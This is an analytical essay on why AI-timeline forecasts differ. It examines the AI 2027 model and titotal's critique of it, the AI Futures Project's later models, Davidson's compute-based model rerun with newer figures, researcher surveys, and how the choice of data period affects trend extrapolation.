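Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply, which is a slightly higher bar than the automated coder. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

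The simpler of their two models extended METR's trend. It started from the 15-minute horizon and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In roughly half of the simulations the doubling time stayed the same, and in a tenth the doublings became slower. The other 40 to 45% used a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then

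time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

With T at 4.5 months, Jurkovic's target takes 29 months instead of the 45 it would take at a constant pace, and Lifland's takes 37 months instead of 73. The curve narrows the gap between them from 28 months to about 8 because the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, so the total can never exceed that, however many doublings it includes.

The model then added a second source of acceleration, the help that AI gives AI researchers. The speed-up factor started at 1.1 and, with Lifland's estimates, reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Every simulation included this speed-up, so even those labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially over calendar time.

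The second model, which the authors preferred, first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then added time for AI to close the remaining gaps between passing such a test and doing an engineer's job, such as the need to work with much larger bodies of code.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of both models and their code. titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Because the 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, the curve reaches infinity on the same date even if today's AI can do almost nothing. Another critic had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Every simulation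 also used the same 10% reduction, with no allowance for uncertainty about it.

titotal found the arguments for the curve weak. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them than they used to. But this makes progress look faster than it really is, since a shrinking delay squeezes the release dates together. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

A reader of the critique noticed that the mixture of curves strongly affects the median. More than 40% of the simulations are superexponential, and nearly all of those finish early, so the median falls among the fastest exponential simulations. Widening the uncertainty about the doubling time makes those fast simulations even faster, which moves the median earlier.

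titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI over that period was 3 to 30%. In the second model, the authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. And a graph that the authors had shared as the path of *AI 2027* came from neither model.

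To show how weakly METR's results constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the results, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the two targets.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Lifland's target (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
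| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. Mid-2026 has since passed, and the AI Futures Project was still forecasting the easier milestone, the automated coder, that August. The remaining curves range from 2027 to never, and they differ mainly in the shape that the forecaster chose.

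Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a detailed reply later in the year. The most important mistake was in the research speed-up. The code increased the speed-up factor from 1.1 to 8.5 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the halfway value √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to increase only the extra speed this way, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives a halfway value of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing this error made the median forecast nine months later.

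Applying every correction from the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, plus a few from the authors, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors apologised for the graph and relabelled it, added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition, and dropped the RE-Bench step from their next model.

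They defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argue first that an AI better than people at every coding task would have an infinite horizon, because it would succeed on tasks of any length. If researchers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computation, the curve must eventually bend upwards. They also argue that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes mostly specialised knowledge, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand takes mostly planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so the later doublings should be easier. In reply to the point about nanoseconds, they said that an AI with a horizon that short would be at a much earlier point on the curve, where doublings are slower.

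titotal was unconvinced. On the authors' median assumptions, the horizon would at one stage go from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, and companies can't gather much more computation or data in five weeks. The two sides partly meant different things by a horizon. Lifland and Kokotajlo were comparing AI with people, so that an AI which beats people at everything has no limit. titotal was thinking of how hard the tasks are in themselves, and however capable an AI is, some task will be too hard for it.

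The argument for an eventual upward bend is reasonable if such an AI is possible, but neither it nor METR's data so far can show whether the bend comes at horizons of a week or a century. The authors relied more on these arguments than on the recent speed-up in the data, which they didn't consider strong evidence.

### The AI Futures model of December 2025

In a later model, the AI Futures Project first relates time horizons to effective compute, then explicitly sets the time horizon an automated coder would need and finds the effective compute that corresponds to it. Finally, it forecasts when a company will have that much effective compute.

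A simple example helps explain why forecasting from effective compute is better than extending a line over the calendar. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and horizons double three times a year, so each order of magnitude of compute brings three doublings. An automated coder ten doublings away then needs 3.3 more orders of magnitude. If nothing changes, it arrives in 3.3 years, the same as if we extended the line on METR's chart.

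The first change the model allows for is slower growth in inputs such as chips and staff. If effective compute grows by only half an order of magnitude a year, the automated coder takes 6.7 years to arrive.

Research automation, by contrast, makes the forecast date earlier. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the 3.3 years become 1.7. In December 2025 the size of this effect was mostly guesswork, and the AI Futures Project said only that it was probably above zero. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides an outside estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, mostly due to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report's range as 1.3 to 3. The report was the main influence on Lifland's 2027 median, though METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible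 interpretation.

The third change was still a superexponential curve, but a milder one. In Lifland's median case, each doubling needs 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. In the example, ten doublings then take 2.4 orders of magnitude instead of 3.3, and the horizon becomes infinite after 4.2. Lifland suspected that even this curve made doublings easier too early. His programming experience suggested that they would become much easier only once tasks took weeks or months.

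The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different values for all these quantities. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet and for shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model's, but he mostly deferred to the model.

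### Coding uplift and revenue

Coding uplift, which the group added in August 2026, gives forecasts a clearer endpoint than a time horizon does. An uplift of 1 means AI gives engineers no help, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus 1, which measures the amount of help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a requirement of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. The help has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

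log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings

At five months each, that is about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. It would pass 20 in May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues give for this simple version.

Kokotajlo's least certain number is the present uplift. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them 4 times as fast. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, has a smaller effect, adding under four months.

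The doubling time also rests partly on surveys of Anthropic staff. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, which would mean a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The forecasters argue that if employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the growth rate is still about right. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

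In the full model, the present uplift and its growth rate determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Uplift also grows somewhat faster near the end, as AI takes over the last coding tasks that still need people. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, raised the possibility that growth could slow instead if engineers become limited by how far they can trust the AI's judgement and intentions, which might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

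The revenue version replaces uplift with the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and colleagues relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the current rate. They also had to guess a company's yearly revenue when it first has an automated coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, guessing a tenth of the true figure makes the date about 15 months too early. The method also ignores other influences on revenue, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

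Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight, then combined the results of the three methods and adjusted them by judgement. In their August forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development, the median date for the automated coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

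The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result before he settled his uplift estimates. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be from three separate forecasts, because all three methods estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs and then use the same model to calculate when companies will have it. If that model is wrong about how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

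## Where the difference in years comes from

Cotra's 2020 report has a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, and Lifland's December 2025 forecast has a median of mid-2032 for the automated coder. Some of the 18-year gap comes from the methods, which differ in how they estimate the progress needed for advanced AI and the speed of that progress. But Lifland also wrote five years later, chose a milestone that looks easier, and allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, which Cotra had mostly left out. These differences don't depend on the method, since a requirements-based forecast could include all three.

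### Davidson's model with newer data

The effect of the publication date is easiest to see when someone reruns an old model. Davidson's 2023 model, which adds automated AI research to Cotra's method, originally gave a date of about 2040 for full economic automation. Full automation means AI that could do any task people did in 2020, at a competitive price and with at most a year of preparation. A 2025 recalculation kept the model's structure and changed two inputs.

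One setting was the growth of effective compute, originally about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI had since measured training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together make roughly 12-fold growth a year. With only this setting changed, the model's date for full automation is late 2034.

The other change was to the training requirement. Davidson had used 10³⁶ FLOP, based on the same biological reasoning as Cotra's. The recalculation was based instead on what AI could already do in late 2024. By its estimates, models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by value. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes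 four more. A system at 2.5% therefore needs a little over five more orders of magnitude, which lowers the requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. With only this change, the model gives a date of 2032.

| Version of Davidson's model | Requirement (FLOP) | Initial growth in effective compute | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | 10³⁶ | 2.5-fold a year | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | 10³⁶ | 12-fold a year | Late 2034 |
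| Lower requirement only | 2 × 10³² | 2.5-fold a year | 2032 |
| Both changes | 2 × 10³² | 12-fold a year | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone makes the forecast about five years earlier, and the lower requirement alone makes it about eight years earlier. Together they make it eleven years earlier rather than thirteen, because a lower requirement leaves fewer years for faster growth to cut. Growth therefore accounts for three to five of the eleven years, depending on which change is counted first, and the requirement accounts for the other six to eight. The author attributes about half of the shift to growth, which is right if growth is counted first and the final date is rounded to 2030.

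Only the change in growth keeps the original method, since Cotra and Davidson already used measured trends in computation and algorithms, and anyone repeating their work in 2025 would have used the newer figures. The lower requirement comes from observing what AI can do and adding the remaining distance, as a trend-based forecaster does with METR's latest time horizon. That distance is still a theoretical estimate, which Davidson based on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The forecast with both changes is therefore a hybrid, and more than half of the reduction in years comes from observing recent AI performance.

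The evidence for the 2.5% was thin. In July 2024, METR found that leading models did about as well on its tasks as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. That November, it found that newer models matched researchers who had about four hours for RE-Bench. Neither result measures what share of research AI can automate. The author thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible, and checked the low end by estimating that, at 1%, a researcher paid $500,000 a year might pay something like $500 a month for AI tools. The 2.5% also describes only AI research, while the requirement covers the whole economy. If AI is unusually good at the coding that AI research involves, the new requirement is too low.

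An error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by fewer years than it used to. At 12-fold annual growth, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by 11 months instead of two and a half years. The 33 years between the dates for Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors would shrink to 12 if growth could last that long.

The author didn't expect the pace to continue beyond 2030, because each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. The recalculation therefore ends with three scenarios, with numbers the author adjusted by hand. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, even with growth slowing modestly. The aggressive scenario reaches it by the end of 2026, which is no longer plausible. In the conservative scenario, the AI of 2024 can automate only 1% of research tasks, going from 1% to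 100% takes eight orders of magnitude instead of six, and growth slows sharply. Full automation then arrives in about 2035, still five years before the original date.

### Feedback from automated AI research

Dividing the distance by the growth rate, with no feedback at all, gives a rough idea of what feedback contributes to these dates. Suppose the leading models had 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute at the end of 2024. With Davidson's original requirement and growth rate, they would reach full automation in about 2047, and his model gives 2040. With the lower requirement alone, the division gives 2038 and the model gives 2032. With both changes, the division gives late 2029 and the model late 2028. (With faster growth alone, the division gives 2033, slightly earlier than the model, because the author entered the new growth figures cautiously.)

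Feedback, including the extra investment that useful AI attracts, saves six or seven years when growth is slow and about one year when it is fast. AI can speed up research substantially only after it can do a fair share of the work, so feedback mostly shortens the time needed for the last few orders of magnitude. Those take ten years at the old growth rate and less than four at the new one. By the recalculation's estimate, feedback brings the central scenario forward by one or two years, and AI would reach full automation by about 2030 without feedback.

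Trend-based forecasts depend on the same assumption. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by about five years on Lifland's median settings. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, although discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Another year came from counting the computation that experiments need, one from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one from changes to other estimates.

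The shape of the trend also matters. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the superexponential curve with a plain exponential delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they have recently, even the plain exponential reaches it in 2030. These choices within a single method move the date by as much as the newer growth figures moved Davidson's.

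Erdil, who has used both methods, expects feedback to have little effect until AI has automated much of the economy. He argues that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much earlier, and that research also needs computing power and data, which additional automated researchers can't supply by thinking. He sees about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He admits his arguments are not very strong. Someone who agrees with him will get later dates from either method.

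### The milestone being forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, shows how far the choice of milestone can move a date. The median was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, with different groups answering the two questions. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone should have reached the second, or be close to it.

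Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The researchers who answered about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. This may have made them think of the hardest jobs to automate. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

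AI Impacts, the research project behind the surveys, ran another in December 2024 and presents it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, and AI Impacts still could not fully explain it.

The form of the question affects the forecast even when the milestone is the same. Half of the 2023 respondents estimated how likely a milestone was to arrive by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would have given chances of arriving. For machines that can do every task, the first group forecast a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group forecast the same chance within 17.

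The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. A company must be selling the system. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panellists also estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would first exist.

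The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so an unconditional median would be later than the headline year of 2050.

The same panel estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The table shows the panel's answers beside those from the researcher surveys.

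| Who answered | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | All tasks: 2047 | All occupations: 2116 | 69 years |
| AI researchers, 2024 | All tasks: 2042 | All occupations: 2098 | 56 years |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | AGI, if before 2100: 2050 | 20 years |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2028 | AGI, if before 2100: 2047 | 19 years |

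Every difference in the table is larger than the 18-year gap between Cotra's and Lifland's forecasts. The choice of milestone may not explain all of that gap, but a comparison of methods is unreliable unless it accounts for the choice.

Some definitions of AGI are both too strict and too lenient. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition requires robotics, though an AI could do most remote jobs without it. The definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so an AI could also meet it and still be unable to do those jobs.

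Forecasts may also differ because some date what AI can do and others date what people use it for. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a median of 2034 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, based partly on METR's time horizons. It forecasts workplace adoption separately, with even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level. A forecaster with the same views about the technology could therefore give a date in the 2040s for the change in employment.

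Neither method requires a particular milestone, but each makes some milestones easier to forecast. Trend-based forecasters need a milestone close to something people have measured, and the best measurements are of coding. Requirements-based forecasters compare AI with a whole brain, so they tend to predict when AI will be able to do everything a brain can.

### From test results to real work

An AI that does well on tests may still be far from able to do a job. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that tests work best on tasks with a clear right answer. Companies can also train AI most easily on these tasks by trial and error, because a computer can check whether the model succeeded. An employee, by contrast, may get conflicting feedback from several people and find out only months later whether the work was any good. Much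 of a job also depends on information the AI doesn't have. A language model can write good emails, but it can't easily follow up on a conversation between two colleagues if nobody has told it what they discussed.

The delay this causes depends on whether the shortfall is constant or growing. If an AI's time horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on tests, reaching a given target takes 3.3 extra doublings, or 13 months at one doubling every four months. If it is always a hundredth, the delay is still only a little over two years. But if the horizon on real work doubles half as often, the remaining time to the target is twice as long. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI concern the growth rate, so they are a more serious objection to trend-based dates than the observation that AI does worse on messy tasks.

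The expert panel's answers suggest that this distance explains most of the panel's late date for AGI. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings away, which would take about ten months at a four-month pace, so on that trend AI would reach it in early 2027. The experts' median forecast for eight hours is 2030, about three years later. The other twenty years separate an AI that can do a day's programming from one the panel would accept as AGI.

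People's experience of AI at work also differs. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, 59% of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts the time they spend on tasks that suit it to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Expectations differ too. Among US adults, 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expect the discovery and more than half expect AI to be able to do 80% of their work.

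The staff may be further along in using AI because they have better tools and more practice. Or their jobs may involve an unusual amount of the work that AI does well, in which case their experience is a poor guide to other people's jobs. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because Sacher and colleagues asked people what they had noticed and what they expected, but didn't measure their output. This matters for trend-based forecasts because some of them, including the AI Futures Project's extrapolation of coding uplift, rely on surveys of Anthropic staff.

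### When extrapolation gives a later date

Trend-based forecasts give earlier dates partly because forecasters extend the fastest trends. Besides Nvidia's revenue, Erdil considered labour's share of US income, which automation should eventually reduce. That share has changed so slowly that extending the trend puts full automation a century or more away.

Labour's share of income is a poor measure of AI's progress because it can stay high long after automation is well under way. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but labour's share falls by only a quarter, from 60% to 45%.

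Erdil preferred Nvidia's revenue, partly because it covers chip purchases by the whole AI industry. He derived his $20 trillion threshold from US wages. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same proportions everywhere would give $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

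His date of seven or eight years away assumed a constant growth rate. But from early 2023 until Erdil wrote in April 2025, its annual revenue had been rising by roughly $20 billion every quarter, rather than by the same percentage. At that pace, adding $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He thought this far too pessimistic and expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last, seven doublings take 26 years instead of seven.

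Erdil's precedent was the internet. The yearly revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since. Someone extrapolating the 1990s growth in 2000 would have been badly wrong within a few years. Erdil thinks AI could escape this pattern, because AI that automates most of the economy could raise the output that pays for more AI. But he doesn't expect that to help until late in the process.

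Extrapolating from a list of what AI can do gives even later dates. The main example in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the pace they described, the remaining progress would take a century or longer. Grace and colleagues asked researchers much the same question in 2023, and the median extrapolation reached human level in 19 years. Eleven years of progress in AI had moved the date from nearly the same calculation forward by at least seventy years.

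Erdil attributes this to the tasks that AI can't yet do at all. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a list of AI's important abilities that didn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Anyone who expected future AI only to do the items on the list better and more cheaply would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu counted 20% of tasks as exposed to language models and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of those tasks by 15% raises productivity on them by about 18%, which adds about 0.8% across the economy, close to the published figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for somewhat better language models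 but rejects it as a forecast of AI, because it leaves out the value of anything AI will learn to do.

For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil recommended starting from the brain. It shows that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to run a mind and that 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train one, given the right learning algorithm and as much data as a person takes in while growing up. AI companies had already passed both figures and had enough data for most tasks, so they lacked only the algorithm. Evolution found one using less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. AI companies had used at most about 10³⁰ FLOP on their own search, and Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to turn up in any of the fifteen orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, companies have a 20% chance of finding it in the three they cross by 2030. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then said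 the true figure should be well above 10%, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The calculation assumes an even spread over fifteen orders of magnitude, which is convenient but has little evidence behind it. Still, this theoretical method gives an earlier date than the extrapolations from Hanson and Acemoglu, because it finds a real chance of human-level AI within five years and they gave it almost none.

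Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at least badly, and reasoning from the brain is better for the rest. His criticism applies less to METR's trend than to a list of abilities, because METR's long tasks include many that earlier models could not do at all. METR's trend also follows exponential growth, whereas Hanson's experts in effect assumed linear growth. But it mostly measures software work, and provides little evidence about abilities that AI hasn't begun to show in other fields.

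### The gap after matching dates and milestones

Comparing only calculations from 2025 removes most of the difference in publication date.

| Calculation | Method | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, newer growth figures only | Requirements-based | All economic tasks | Late 2034 |
| Davidson's model, requirement also adjusted to AI's abilities in 2024 | Hybrid | All economic tasks | Late 2028 |
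| GATE, median settings | Requirements-based | AGI | 2034 |
| Erdil, computation to run AI workers | Requirements-based | All remote work | About 2045 |
| Erdil, Nvidia's revenue without a slowdown | Trend-based | All remote work | 2032 or 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, AI revenue | Trend-based | Revenue of $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, time horizons | Trend-based | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2032 |

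The date for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, comes from the AI Futures Project. That date and the one from the updated version of Davidson's model are only one to five years later than the trend-based dates, even though they are for a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The hybrid's date is earlier than all of these. So for these models, using 2025 growth figures in all the forecasts removes most of the 18-year difference, even before correcting for the difference in milestones.

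Erdil's two calculations are the most comparable pair in the table because he made them at the same time and for the same milestone. Their dates are about 12 years apart, but he doesn't believe the earlier one because it assumes that growth never slows. When he allows for a slowdown, the revenue trend also takes decades to reach the milestone. The 12-year gap therefore comes from an assumption about future growth, which he could have changed without switching methods.

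Grace and colleagues' survey offers another near match. Extrapolating from the researchers' accounts of past progress gave 19 years to human-level performance, while asking them directly about machines that can do every task gave 24. The extrapolation covers only each researcher's own area of AI, which should take less time to master than every task. It also ignores acceleration, which most of the researchers had noticed, and accounting for it would make the extrapolated date earlier. The first flaw widens the gap between the two estimates and the second narrows it, so the five-year difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the method.

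This evidence suggests that the choice of method accounted for between one and twelve years of the difference between forecasts made around 2025, probably nearer the low end. That difference comes mainly from estimates of how far AI still has to go, because Cotra and Davidson reasoned from biology, while trend-based forecasters start from what AI can already do. Some of it comes from estimates of how fast AI is progressing, because inputs and test results can grow at different rates.

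The range is wide because almost nobody has forecast the same event both ways. Collections of personal forecasts can't supply that comparison. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that people define AGI differently and often change their own definitions between forecasts, so its compiler had to judge which forecasts were similar enough to include. The most useful missing comparison would have one forecaster date the same milestone from both a brain-based requirement and a time-horizon trend, using the same growth figures. The AI Futures Project's model already uses effective compute and could take a requirement from either source.

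No requirements-based calculation in the table is recent enough to compare directly with the forecasts of late 2026. Lifland's 2027 median draws on METR's November report, while none of those calculations uses data from 2026. A direct comparison would attribute the effect of a year of new evidence to the difference in method.

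## The first explanation: recent data get too much weight

Critics who accuse trend-based forecasters of recency bias may mean that a growth rate measured over a short period is unreliable, even if measured carefully. Or they may mean that people give too much weight to whatever is new and vivid, even when they have plenty of older data. The statistical error can make a forecast too early or too late. The psychological bias exaggerates the latest news, so it makes dates too early after a burst of fast progress and too late after a disappointing few months.

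### Slopes from short periods

Suppose METR fits its trend line to n models that come out at even intervals over T years, and their horizons scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of s doublings. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of the mistake in it, is roughly

standard error = (s / T) × √(12 / n)

If six models are released over one year, the true pace is four doublings a year, and results scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the standard error is 0.7 doublings a year. The measured pace will then usually fall between 2.6 and 5.4 doublings a year, which means a doubling time of 2.2 to 4.6 months. With twelve models over two years, the range narrows to between 2.7 and 3.4 months. A longer period helps both because it contains more models and because the same scatter changes the slope of a longer trend line less.

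The first sign that time horizons were growing faster came from only six models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original paper used them to estimate that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024.

An even shorter period produced a larger swing in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* fits one line to Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index before a chosen model and another from that model onwards. If the second line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speed-up of 1.86 times. Starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, more than doubles the estimated speed-up to 4.28 times, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

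The blogger Benjamin Todd argued at the time that one new model should barely change anyone's best guess of the trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible reasons for the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of computation, which would bring forward progress that it couldn't repeat at the same pace. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A third possibility is that AI was learning general skills for long tasks, in which case fast progress would continue. Todd doubted a fourth possibility, that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast.

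Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was consistent with his caution. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above that trend. But it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from its score whether progress on Anthropic's best models had sped up.

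### What the choice of period does to a date

METR has several years of data, and its doubling times show how much the choice of period matters. In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table uses three of METR's doubling times to project growth from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. This is an increase by a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings.

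| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2030 |

These dates are only illustrative, because METR calculated the doubling times before it fixed an error in March 2026, while the 12-hour figure comes from after the fix. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size in the starting point changes the dates by one or two months.

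Using the most recent data instead of the full series moves the forecast date about two years earlier. That matters to a company or government planning for 2028, but it is small compared with the gap between trend-based dates and a forecast of 2050. For horizons to reach 2,000 hours only in 2050, they would have to double about every 39 months from now, which is six times METR's longest estimate of the doubling time. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow sharply, or that a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks is still far from AGI. Either view could be right, but giving 2019 and 2025 equal weight is not enough to support it.

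Recency bias could matter more over a longer period. Even METR's full series covers only seven years, all within the boom in large neural networks. Extending it to 2030 assumes that the boom will last, but the history of AI since the 1950s includes long stretches of slow progress. The outside-view models that gave dates beyond 2100 put most of their weight on that older history. A forecaster deciding how much the 1970s should count has to judge whether the causes of progress are still the same, which can't be determined by fitting a line to the data.

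### Evidence from finance and psychology

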